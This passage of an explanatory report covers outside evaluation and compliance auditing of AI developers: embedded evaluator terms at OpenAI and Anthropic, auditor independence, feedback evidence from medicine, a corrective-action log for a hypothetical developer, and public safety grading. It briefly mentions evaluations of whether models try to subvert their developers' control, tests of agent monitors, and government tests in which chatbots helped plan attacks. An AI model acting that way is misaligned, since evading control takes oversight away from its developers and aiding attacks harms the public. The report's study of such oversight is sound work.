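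AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, asks that evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose the terms of their access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the pledges but cautioned that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if developers gave their findings little weight. The two companies then took different approaches.

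Anthropic announced its arrangements in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026). According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues.

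UA.News describes three tiers of access, and METR is the only evaluator in the top one. In the lowest tier, organisations such as SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. A headline about "independent evaluators at Anthropic" could refer to any of these very different arrangements.

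OpenAI announced its first agreements a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms are narrower than Altman's promise. Apollo Research has the largest announced team, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will have six weeks from early December. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

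The restrictions on talking to staff drew most of the criticism. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. None of the assessors can read the internal messaging system. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that employees are the ones who tell outsiders what they are missing. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

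Apollo Research also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. The terms, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, do allow Apollo Research to say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. This rule would matter less for an audit of dates and test logs, since a tip from an employee usually leads to a record. It would matter a lot if an employee reported that staff had run a test and deleted the result.

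### Checking a procedure or testing a model

Few of these arrangements would tell anyone whether a developer followed its evaluation procedure.

| Arrangement | What the outsiders examine | Procedure or model |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | The system that monitors AI agents | Neither: a test of a safeguard |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Mostly the model, with some checks on training and monitoring |
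| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Model |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | The tests themselves |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The model's internal workings during training | Model, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Could cover both |

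The November assignments do not include the question from OpenAI's September document of whether teams followed the conditions of their safety cases. A second Transluce assessment, planned for early 2027, may come closest to addressing it. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's plan, under which the assessment would last about eight weeks and include information on how test results feed into decisions to release a model.

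METR's position at Anthropic is more promising, because its remit covers safety practices and its staff can look around the company. Neither organization has announced that METR will grade a release against each criterion in Anthropic's framework, though that would be a natural addition.

Outsiders often end up testing models rather than checking whether developers followed their procedures. The evaluators are mostly machine-learning researchers, who are more interested in finding new ways for a model to misbehave than in checking sign-off records. Developers also get more out of model testing. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside evaluations as a supplement to those the company runs under its own safety framework. The company uses them to get a second opinion on the model and remains responsible for the framework evaluations itself.

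A compliance audit is an assessment as defined in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), so it can draw on documents, interviews and process reviews as well as tests. The audit team needs people who are good at reading records and persistent about gaps in them. It also needs at least one person who understands the tests well enough to know that a copy of the model with its refusals intact is the wrong one to use. A financial auditor and a former evaluator might make a better pair than two evaluators.

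### Who pays and who selects

*Frontier AI Auditing* gives the usual reason for outside checks, that companies should not assess their own work. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, which leaves about two external evaluations per card. The same few evaluators work with multiple developers, and in some cases developers fund the organisations that help evaluate them. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources provides most of the funding.

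The study covers only the evaluations that developers chose to cite and the funding that evaluators and funders disclosed. It also counts a quick benchmark and a month of attacks by experts as one evaluation each. A high internal share is not a breach, because in most frameworks developers promise to run the tests themselves. For compliance auditors, the 68% mainly measures how much of the evidence comes from the developers they are checking.

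The AI Evaluator Forum's letter sets minimum conditions for independence. Developers should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on the findings. METR says it accepts no payment for its evaluations, but developers give it access and tokens (the units used to meter model use), which it also uses for research and engineering. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, which will cover the computing costs. Anthropic is also working with Accenture, a large consultancy. To meet the letter's condition on other business, a firm like that would have to show that its evaluation work is not a small addition to a larger contract with the developer.

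Refusing fees removes an evaluator's most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator whose reputation depends on access to the leading companies still has a reason to stay on good terms with them, because each developer decides whom to invite back. No source measures how much this affects findings. Under Transluce's terms, OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and decides on any request for more access. Screening individuals for security risks and conflicts of interest is reasonable, but a developer could use the same veto to keep out a researcher known for awkward questions. Outsiders could not tell the difference unless the developer had to give written reasons.

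Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that standard terms stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and that people moving between a developer and an auditor, in either direction, observe a waiting period. They also propose a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the US board that oversees the accountants of public companies. OpenAI's protocols already have headings for disclosing conflicts and for cooling-off periods. Shopping around is the hardest problem for a voluntary scheme, since nothing stops a developer from dropping an auditor after a poor result. Several developers could address this by paying into a common fund whose trustees assign the auditors for a fixed number of rounds. The developers would have to agree to this before any of them had a bad result.

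### Trade secrets and security

Developers have reasonable grounds for limiting access. Anthropic says that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which carries a Reuters report, describes fears that evaluators working inside one company could take its methods to a rival. The measures under discussion included having company staff observe evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. The report also covers companies' attempts to control what evaluators publish, which is a separate dispute.

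The problem is worse than in ordinary accounting because, as one person told Reuters, the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk can also be what a company regards as crucial intellectual property. Training data is an example. To find out whether training rewarded deception, an evaluator has to look at how the company trained the model, which is also what a competitor would most like to see.

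Brundage and colleagues accept that many details should stay confidential, but note that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and people hired to break into their computer systems. They suggest a few members of an audit team could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or AI systems could summarise material that is too sensitive to share. If the developer's own model wrote the summary, it would be a poor basis for a mark of "met" or "not met".

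The objection is weaker for compliance audits than for any other kind of inside access, because the auditors need so little secret material. They can check that Norland tested the version it sold without access to the model, by comparing the two files' digital fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from each file that change if the file is altered. To count attempts per task they need the log entries but not the questions, and to check a sign-off they need only a name and a date. The biology and cyberattack transcripts are dangerous, but an auditor could sample a handful on a company machine, as METR and Redwood's researchers did with code. A developer that gives six outsiders access to unreleased models could not easily cite trade secrets as a reason for refusing an auditor a list of test dates.

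The precautions also have drawbacks for the audit, since staff may be less frank with an observer in the room. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during outside collaboration. Mowshowitz argues that, whether or not the dismissals were justified, the remaining staff may now be warier of outsiders. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

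### Terms to agree before work starts

For a first round, a contracted reviewer with some of the freedoms of an embedded evaluator is probably the best choice, with two or three people on site for a few weeks after a release. Outsiders can go on scoring public documents meanwhile, which gives a rough check on developers that refuse. The pilots suggest what the contract should contain:

- The auditors can search the systems in which staff launch and record tests, and can pick their own sample.
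- They choose whom to interview, and can speak to people alone.
- They keep a list of every request that the developer refused and publish it. Transluce has secured the right to report what it asked for and what OpenAI declined.
- The developer can redact only from categories fixed in advance, and the auditors can say that a redaction happened and whether it affected their conclusions.
- The complete report goes to the board. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access.
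- The auditors return on a set date to test the corrections.
- If the developer ends the contract early, the auditors can say so publicly.

A developer may well refuse some of these terms, and the auditors then have to decide whether to go ahead anyway. Six weeks of limited access, which Transluce has accepted, can be worthwhile if the final report states the limits. The term auditors should insist on is the right to search, because without it they can confirm only what the developer has chosen to show, and the public could not tell the resulting "met" from one based on a full search.

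## Feeding the findings back so that the developer acts

After auditors have searched the logs and marked the criteria, the developer still has to correct what they found. Most of the evidence on whether feedback leads people to do this comes from medicine. It is less encouraging than the average gain of 6.2 percentage points that Ivers and Foy report from the 2025 Cochrane review, which also contains a much smaller figure.

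### Two averages from the same trials

*Audit and feedback* (Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues, 2025) reviews 292 trials, most often about prescribing (47%) or ordering tests (35%). Its main result is based on 177 trials that compared health professionals who received feedback with others who did not. The median improvement in the desired practice was 2.7 percentage points, with an interquartile range of 0.0 to 8.6. In a quarter of the results, practice stayed the same or got worse, and in another quarter it improved by 8.6 points or more. The mean gain in a meta-analysis of these trials was 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2).

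The two figures differ because a minority of trials had large gains. Suppose five trials found gains of 0, 0, 3, 8 and 20 points. The median is 3, but the one large gain pulls the mean up to 6.2. The reviewers' mean also gives more weight to trials with larger effective samples, adjusted because patients in the same clinic tend to get similar treatment and because some trials reported several outcomes. A health ministry that sends feedback to thousands of clinics can plan on something like the mean, since large gains in some places make up for failures elsewhere. A single organisation should expect something closer to the median.

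The reviewers also express the gain as an odds ratio of 1.47. If that ratio held at every starting point, feedback would raise compliance from 50% to about 60%, but from 90% to only 93%. The reviewers did find larger effects where compliance started low.

Both averages probably include the effect of other support given alongside the feedback. Professionals also received education in 56% of the trial arms, and effects were larger where more support of this kind was added. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate and judged 39% of the trials to be at high risk of bias.

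More trials have not raised the estimated gain. The 2012 version of the review covered 140 trials and found a median gain of 4.3 points, according to *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods*. *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science?*, a cumulative analysis of those trials, found that the estimate had already settled by 2003, after the first 30.

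Feedback may have less effect when the aim is to stop a practice. The meta-analysis *Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care* pooled six studies of feedback against low-value care and found a slight reduction (odds ratio 0.82, low certainty). The prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new setting would probably fall, was 0.48 to 1.40, so another clinic could provide more low-value care after feedback. This is relevant to AI developers because launching a model before its tests finish is also a practice to stop.

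### Which features of feedback help

The Cochrane reviewers used regressions to look for features associated with larger effects. The right-hand column of the table lists possible ways for auditors to apply each result to Norland.

| Feature of the feedback | Effect in the regressions | Use with a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Results for one person instead of a team | Larger | Take each finding to whoever made the decision |
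| Comparison with top performers or a benchmark | Larger | Show Norland a rival that published its system card on launch day |
| Comparison with the average of all peers | Not significant | Leave out industry averages |
| A local champion whom the recipient knows | Larger | Ask a respected engineer at Norland to help present the findings |
| Interactive delivery, instead of only written or lecture-style | Larger | Go through the draft in a meeting |
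| Facilitation, meaning help with using the feedback | Larger | Help staff work out why a step failed |
| An action plan | Larger | Attach a specific correction to every finding |
| Developing the plan jointly | Not significant | Let either side write the first version |
| Number of indicators | Not significant | Keep all ten criteria |
| Repeated delivery | Smaller | Re-audit in order to measure, without relying on repetition to motivate |

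These results are suggestive at best. This kind of regression compares trials that had a feature with trials that lacked it, after adjusting for the starting level of practice and the number of extras. Nobody assigned the features at random, so researchers who recruited a local champion may also have had more money, more motivated clinics or an easier problem to fix. According to *A systematic review of electronic audit and feedback*, such comparisons are too indirect to support firm conclusions.

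In the 2012 version of the review, repeated feedback was associated with larger effects, as control theory predicts, but in the 2025 version it was associated with smaller ones, which the reviewers had not expected. Perhaps researchers repeat feedback when a problem is hard to fix, or perhaps recipients stop reading after the first few reports. Neither version settles what happens after feedback ends, which other studies have examined.

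Head-to-head trials, which randomise professionals to different kinds of feedback, are better evidence. *What do we know about how to do audit and feedback?* counted only five such comparisons in an earlier review of 85 trials. By 2025, these trials supported comparing recipients with their peers over giving no comparison, and designing feedback so that recipients can spot and act on the most important items. According to the lay summary of Cochrane's *Audit and feedback*, the method "works best" with comparisons to top performers, a focus on important areas and tips for making changes. The reviewers' own conclusion is more cautious and calls for further research to confirm all these features.

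Facilitation is hard to copy because trials have used the word for very different things. Sykes, Rosenberg-Yunger and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the content and delivery of feedback facilitation co-interventions*, examined the 104 trials that included it. The help lasted from 15 minutes to 30 hours, over one to 42 sessions, and combined a median of three of 26 methods. Only 46 of the 104 descriptions covered how anyone explored the reasons for poor performance, and 46 covered how anyone chose the improvements. Auditors who want to facilitate would do best to start with those two tasks, because a correction that does not address the reason for a failure is unlikely to last.

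### From doctors to an AI developer

Most recipients in the Cochrane trials were physicians, who decide mostly alone and can change what they prescribe the next day. A developer is one organisation that makes a few large decisions, each involving many people.

AI developers have too few releases for auditors to separate the effect of feedback from luck, a new head of safety or a simpler model. Norland's November audit had ten criteria, so a gain of 6 points would be about half of one criterion. Trials can detect a change that small because they pool the decisions of many doctors. Auditors can still follow each finding and see what the developer did about it, which is weaker evidence than a trial but much easier to get.

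Identifying the right recipient is also harder. Norland's framework requires ten attempts at each cyberattack task, but the logs showed four. The engineer who ran the test may have known this and had no computing time for the other six. In that case, feedback to the engineer would change nothing, even though the trial evidence supports giving people their individual results. The auditors should take the finding to whoever allocates the computing time. Similarly, Sykes and colleagues want future work in medicine to address "opportunity", meaning things outside the individual, such as protected time.

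*Impact of provider feedback on quality improvement in rehabilitation services* is closer to the AI case than most of the trials, because the recipients were whole institutions. Each received its own audit results beside a benchmark. The indicators with the most room to improve showed no significant improvement, and pass rates stayed low for important parts of patients' follow-up. The researchers point to earlier studies in which professionals thought their pass rates were high enough, did not consider an indicator essential, thought improvement infeasible, or lacked support from their organisation. All four reasons are easy to imagine at Norland, where a manager might consider six criteria out of ten respectable, or regard a system card that comes out eleven days late as a formality.

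This study gives reason not to assume that a developer will start with its worst result. But it was an interrupted time series, which compares trends before and after feedback, and it covered only one field of care, so it does not show that feedback to organisations fails in general.

Comparison with top performers transfers better to AI developers, though only for criteria that several of them share. Frameworks differ too much to rank developers meaningfully on overall compliance, but the auditors can compare the dates of system cards, the length of outside testing and whether tests covered the released version. Norland's managers may find it harder to call a two-week attack by outside testers impractical if a competitor has arranged one.

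A developer could also have a local champion, since many employ people who argued for more testing before the launch. A junior researcher who sides with the auditors in a dispute over a launch date may suffer for it later, so a senior engineer or a board member would be a safer choice.

### What developers do with outside findings now

Developers already get plenty of feedback from outsiders, mainly about their models and seldom about their procedures. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for public evidence that companies had acted on it. The Belfer Center is a research centre at Harvard. The researchers narrowed down the findings in stages:

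1. They gathered 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings in them.
2. They classified 211 as adverse. An adverse finding had to be empirical, concern an identifiable model or developer, and point to something that could be a credible safety hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks.
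3. They applied predefined criteria for significant risk, which 179 findings met.
4. For each of the 179 they looked for a specific and proportionate response by the company. It had to be a definite mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company had to have documented it publicly and explicitly attributed it to the finding.

The researchers found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86%). Governments did little more. The researchers documented some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

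The 86% measures missing public records, and companies can act without leaving one. A company might fix a weakness quietly, because an announcement would help attackers. It might announce a new safeguard without crediting the evaluator, or deal with the problem while training its next model. It might also have good reasons to think the finding was wrong. The coding groups all of these companies with one that never read the report. Coders also have to judge whether a response was "proportionate", so a stricter or more lenient coder would get a different percentage.

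The true rate of inaction is therefore probably lower, though it could still be high. If companies had dealt with half of the 154 findings without saying so publicly, 77 of the 179 (43%) would remain. Casper and colleagues claim only that there is "limited public evidence" of consistent responses that outsiders can attribute and verify.

The coding can also err in the other direction, because a company that announces a mitigation and credits the evaluator is coded as having responded, whether or not the mitigation works. For example, a public statement about OpenAI's unverified patches after the METR and Redwood pilot could meet the definition.

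Many of the reports probably had no set procedure for delivery or response. An academic group can post a paper online without sending it to the company, and the company has no duty to answer it. The researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems, verifying the fixes and following up could make companies act more consistently. A compliance audit under contract is a good place to try such procedures, since the auditor and the developer already know whom to contact.

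### A procedure for feedback

Evaluators work without uniform rules and have less power than the companies they assess, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports. The auditors and the developer should therefore write the procedure into their contract before there are any findings to argue about. It could run as follows:

1. The auditors send a private draft to the staff who ran the tests and the executive who approved the release. For each finding they give the criterion, the evidence and the mark, and then they go through the draft in a meeting.
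2. The developer has a fixed period, say ten working days, to correct errors of fact.
3. The developer names one owner for each finding, with the authority and budget to correct it.
4. The owner and the auditors agree on a corrective action and a deadline.
5. The developer replies to each finding in writing. It accepts the finding and will correct it, accepts it and will not, or disputes it, with reasons in every case.
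6. The auditors verify each correction from records that they collect themselves.

The draft is private so that the auditors can fix their mistakes before anyone else relies on the findings, and staff may be franker in private. The risk is that the developer uses the correction period to negotiate the marks. The auditors should change a mark if Norland produces a log that shows ten attempts per task, but not if Norland argues that four attempts were enough. That argument should go into the written reply. The auditors should also keep the draft marks and record the reason for every change, so that the board can see whether the findings became milder between the draft and the final report.

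A recent US government audit shows how a written exchange between auditors and developers can let readers see which objections the auditors accepted. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, secretly tested whether Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT would help plan attacks. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that all four companies replied in writing. GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests captured a single point in time, involved too few trials for statistical significance and did not support comparisons between the platforms. OpenAI asked where the details in the attack plans had come from. GAO pointed to more information in its methodology and maintained that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack.

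Some disagreements will remain after the developer replies. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter asks companies to let evaluators share how their conclusions differ from those of company employees. In a compliance audit, this would mean printing each disputed finding beside the developer's reply, in each party's own words.

A 90-day deadline for correcting a finding does not help if Norland launches its next model after 30 days, because the harm comes from releases. For most findings, it would be better to require the correction by a fixed date or before the next customer gets access, whichever comes first. The exceptions are findings about a model that is already on sale. Customers are now using Norland's fast variant, which never had its cyberattack test, so a deadline of two or three weeks seems reasonable.

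Verification is the step outsiders most often have to do without. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes a fuller version of it, for a proposed system in which a public body would designate and oversee private verifiers. The company would document its corrective actions and justifications and submit them to the verifier and the oversight body. The verifier would then retest in proportion to the problem and check whether the correction had broken anything related. Compliance auditors need to make the same check. Norland could find time for the two-week outside attack by cutting its own cyberattack test short, so the auditors should re-mark the neighbouring criteria as well as the one that failed.

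Auditors can verify a change to a procedure more conclusively than a change to a model, but often later. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure that test results apply much beyond the settings in which researchers tested the model, and a retest after a fix has the same problem. By contrast, auditors can check records to see whether an outside team attacked the safeguards for two weeks. But nobody can confirm that Norland has fixed this step until it prepares another release. Before then, auditors can verify only that it has signed a contract with an outside team and scheduled the two weeks.

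### The corrective-action log

The auditors and the developer should keep all of this in one log. After the November audit, the entries for Norland might look like this.

| Finding | Corrective action | Owner | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast variant had only the biology test | Run the cyberattack test on it | Head of evaluations | 1 December | Verified: the auditors found the full run in the logs |
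| Four attempts per task instead of ten | Reserve computing time for ten | Head of computing | Next release | Fixed, according to Norland: budget approved |
| No outside attack on the safeguards | Hire a team and add two weeks to the schedule | Chief operating officer | Next release | Answered: no contract yet |
| System card eleven days late | None proposed | None | None | No answer |

Suppose the auditors then add their findings from the May release and from several smaller updates, and the log grows to 20 findings. Norland has answered 12 of them. It says it has fixed eight of those, and the auditors have verified five of the eight fixes.

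| Stage | Findings | Share of all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Answered in writing | 12 | 60% |
| Fixed, according to Norland | 8 | 40% |
| Fixed and verified by the auditors | 5 | 25% |

Norland could truthfully tell the press that it had responded to 60% of the findings, while a critic could truthfully say that the auditors had confirmed corrections for only a quarter. Publishing a single rate would let either side choose the number that suits it. The three rates also lead to different next steps. Eight findings have no answer, so the auditors should ask the board who is responsible for them. Norland has answered four more without fixing them, and the auditors need to find out whether it has refused, run out of money or simply not started. The auditors have yet to check the last three, and the delay may be theirs.

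All three rates should use the same denominator. Otherwise, Norland could report that it had fixed eight of the 12 findings it answered, or 67%, and that the auditors had verified five of its eight fixes, or 63%. Both percentages leave out the eight findings that it ignored. A finding should leave the total only if the auditors withdraw it because the facts were wrong, and they should publish the number withdrawn.

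The number of fixes is provisional until the auditors have checked them all. If they check the remaining three and find that one has not worked, the number of fixes falls from eight to seven, the number verified rises from five to seven, and both rates become 35%. The failed fix goes back into the log with a new deadline. The auditors should mark it "checked and failed", which is a worse result than "not yet checked".

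The rates don't reflect how serious the findings are. If the five verified corrections all concern dates and wording in system cards, Norland has made 25% progress by count but almost none on preventing harm. The auditors could mark the serious findings in the draft, before they know which ones Norland will fix, and report the three rates separately for those.

Outsiders who apply the Belfer definition to Norland would see only what the company had published. If Norland announced two of its eight fixes and credited the auditors, outsiders would count responses to two of the 20 findings, or 10%, although the company says it has fixed 40% and the auditors have confirmed 25%. A developer that fixes what its auditors find therefore has its own reason to let them publish the log.

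## Publishing the results

Norland would probably welcome publication of a log full of verified fixes but resist publication of one full of unanswered findings, so the auditors need to settle before the audit starts whether they will publish the results under Norland's name. Private feedback already reaches the people who can make corrections. Publication adds pressure from everyone else, but it may also lead staff to say less to the auditors and the next developer to refuse an audit.

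### What naming adds to private feedback

The closest comparison of public reporting and private feedback comes from Wisconsin. In *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* (2003), Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler studied a safety report that an employers' cooperative had published on 24 hospitals in one part of the state. They randomly assigned the state's other general hospitals to receive either a private report on their own performance or no report. In a later survey of all three groups, the hospitals in the public report had taken on more improvement work than the other two groups, particularly where their scores were low. A follow-up, *Hospital Performance Reports* (2005), found that care had improved in the clinical area that the public report covered. Consumers' opinions of the hospitals had also changed, but market shares had not.

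The researchers did not choose the publicly reported hospitals at random. All of them were in an area where employers cared enough about quality to produce a report, and that interest may have led the hospitals to improve even without the report. The researchers randomised only the comparison between a private report and no report.

The broader medical evidence is weaker. Metcalfe, Rios Diaz and colleagues (2018) reviewed 12 studies in the Cochrane review *Impact of Public Release of Performance Data on the Behaviour of Healthcare Consumers and Providers*. They found low-certainty evidence that publication makes little or no difference to which providers patients use, but slightly improves some patient outcomes. They judged the evidence inadequate to guide policy. They examined whether publication works at all, not whether it adds anything to private feedback.

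The strongest result comes from workplace safety. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration began to issue press releases about sites fined more than a cutoff of about $40,000. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) compared compliance near sites just above and just below the cutoff, since these sites should be much alike apart from the press release. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other sites in the same industry within five kilometres. Johnson estimated that the agency would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

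Johnson's result is about the neighbours of the company named in the press release. This is encouraging for publishing AI developers' audits, because there are so few developers that each would read the others' audits. A published finding that Norland skipped its outside attack could lead a rival to check its own schedule. But the press releases also announced fines, so employers learned that the regulator was willing to punish companies as well as embarrass them.

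Public naming did less for clinical trials, where sponsors faced little risk of punishment. US law requires the sponsors of many trials to post results on a public registry within a year of completion. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covers 4,209 trials that were due to report. Sponsors had posted 41% of the results on time and 64% at all, and compliance had not improved since July 2018. Goldacre's group runs a public website that names sponsors with overdue trials, but the regulator had not fined anyone when the study came out. Nobody knows how low the rate would have been without the website.

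### The nuclear industry's private ratings

The American nuclear industry does not publish its plants' safety ratings. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams that include staff from other plants to examine each site roughly every two years. INPO rates each plant from 1 (best) to 5. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees attributes the system's influence to the operators' chief executives, who learn of each other's ratings at an annual meeting. The industry's insurer also considers the ratings when setting premiums.

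Privacy lets engineers tell visiting engineers about a problem without later reading about it in a newspaper. But private criticism can be ignored, as it was at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania that INPO had criticised for years with little result. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the public regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators were sleeping on duty. Private feedback worked after the shutdown, when INPO took its criticism to the owner's board, which could dismiss the chief executive for ignoring it. The chief executive soon left.

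It is hard to say how much of the nuclear industry's later improvement came from INPO, because the regulator was also tightening its supervision and publishing its inspection reports at the time. INPO's private ratings therefore had a public system behind them. Most utilities in the 1980s also sold power in their own territories and lost nothing by showing a neighbour how they ran a reactor, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and are unlikely to let each other's engineers in. But both industries fear that one company's accident would bring regulation on everybody, so a private meeting of chief executives could be a useful supplement to publication.

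### How publicity could reach a developer

Publication changes behaviour only if somebody reads the results and the developer cares how that person reacts.

Consumers are the least promising audience. The Wisconsin hospitals kept their market shares after their results were published, and people choosing a chatbot know less about biology tests than patients know about hospitals. Businesses and governments have more leverage because they negotiate contracts. A bank or a ministry could add a few lines to a tender requiring its supplier to publish an audit and correct the serious findings.

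Investors now have a reason to read the published results. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares on the stock market. A record of broken safety promises could then become a legal liability for shareholders. But investors may also welcome news that worries safety researchers. In November, METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, which a potential shareholder could have taken as a reason to buy.

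A company's standing among its rivals seems to matter more. Days after Dario Amodei said in September that evaluators should publish without editorial control, OpenAI promised them editorial independence. Both statements were voluntary. This kind of pressure works much better on developers that want a reputation for safety.

Regulators can do more than anyone else with a published finding. California sued OpenAI in the same week in November that the company made agreements with outside assessors, and ITPro quotes the state's attorney general describing the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. An audit that documented skipped tests would be useful evidence in such a case. The prospect of enforcement therefore gives a company a reason both to follow its procedure and to keep auditors from publishing.

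Staff may be the most underrated audience for published results. Johnson's further tests suggested that employers improved safety partly to avoid trouble with their own workers. AI developers depend on a small number of researchers who can easily find another job, and many of them care about safety. Publication would also help an employee who argued unsuccessfully for a longer test, because the result would be on record outside the company. No study has measured this in AI companies, but staff and regulators seem to be more promising audiences than the general public.

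### The AI Safety Index

The best-known public grades for AI developers come from the Future of Life Institute. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the fourth edition since November 2024, covers nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, from risk assessment to governance. It works like this:

1. The institute's staff collect public documents, in this edition up to 3 June, and send each company a 35-question survey. Five of the nine replied.
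2. They sort the evidence into grading sheets by indicator and company.
3. Seven outside experts assign letter grades for whole domains, each grading only domains in their own field. They grade against absolute standards and decide for themselves how much weight each indicator deserves.
4. The staff average the experts' grades in each domain and then average the domains.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score out of 4.3 |
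|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

One company moved up and four moved down, but some of these changes are too small to mean much. The published scores imply that a company must reach a letter's value to get that letter, and C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02. If four experts graded one of the domains and two of them had graded OpenAI one notch (0.3) higher, its overall score would have risen by 0.025 and it would have kept its C+.

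The index also changed between editions. Its staff kept 35 indicators and added two, on major safety incidents and military use, and a new expert joined the panel. Keeping most indicators the same is good practice for tracking companies over time. But the experts choose their own weights and their individual grades stay confidential, so readers cannot distinguish a change in a company's conduct from a change in the panel's priorities.

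Meta is the most obvious example of a company that may have improved because of public grading. It rose from sixth place to fourth, and the panel credited it with a safety framework that describes risks in more detail. But Meta had other reasons to write the framework. According to the index, five companies, including Meta, published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. There is also no ungraded company of similar size to compare it with.

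Other developments during the same period went the wrong way. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits, according to the Future of Life Institute. They did this while receiving public grades for their frameworks. xAI, which had returned the survey for every earlier edition, did not return this one. Poor grades may have put it off, or it may have had other priorities. (Stanford's transparency index has lost participants too.)

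This evidence does not show that the index caused any change. A better test would look at companies' practices rather than their grades. The institute publishes recommendations for each company, for instance that OpenAI should remove its leadership's power to override its safety advisory group. If OpenAI did that and explained why, it would be stronger evidence than any change in its grade. Researchers could also compare practices that the index grades with similar ones it leaves out, much as the Wisconsin study looked at the clinical area in the public report.

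A more basic limitation for a compliance audit is that the index grades companies on what its experts consider good practice. One indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human abilities) until scientists agree that it is safe. A company can follow its own procedure perfectly and still do badly on that indicator. The institute also says that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

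### What a published report should contain

Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed a format for the surrounding facts in *Audit Cards*. They reviewed the literature, interviewed people who work with evaluations, and examined existing reports, most of which left out details such as the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. Their card has six headings, and for Norland's November release it might read as follows.

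| Heading | What the auditors would publish |
|---|---|
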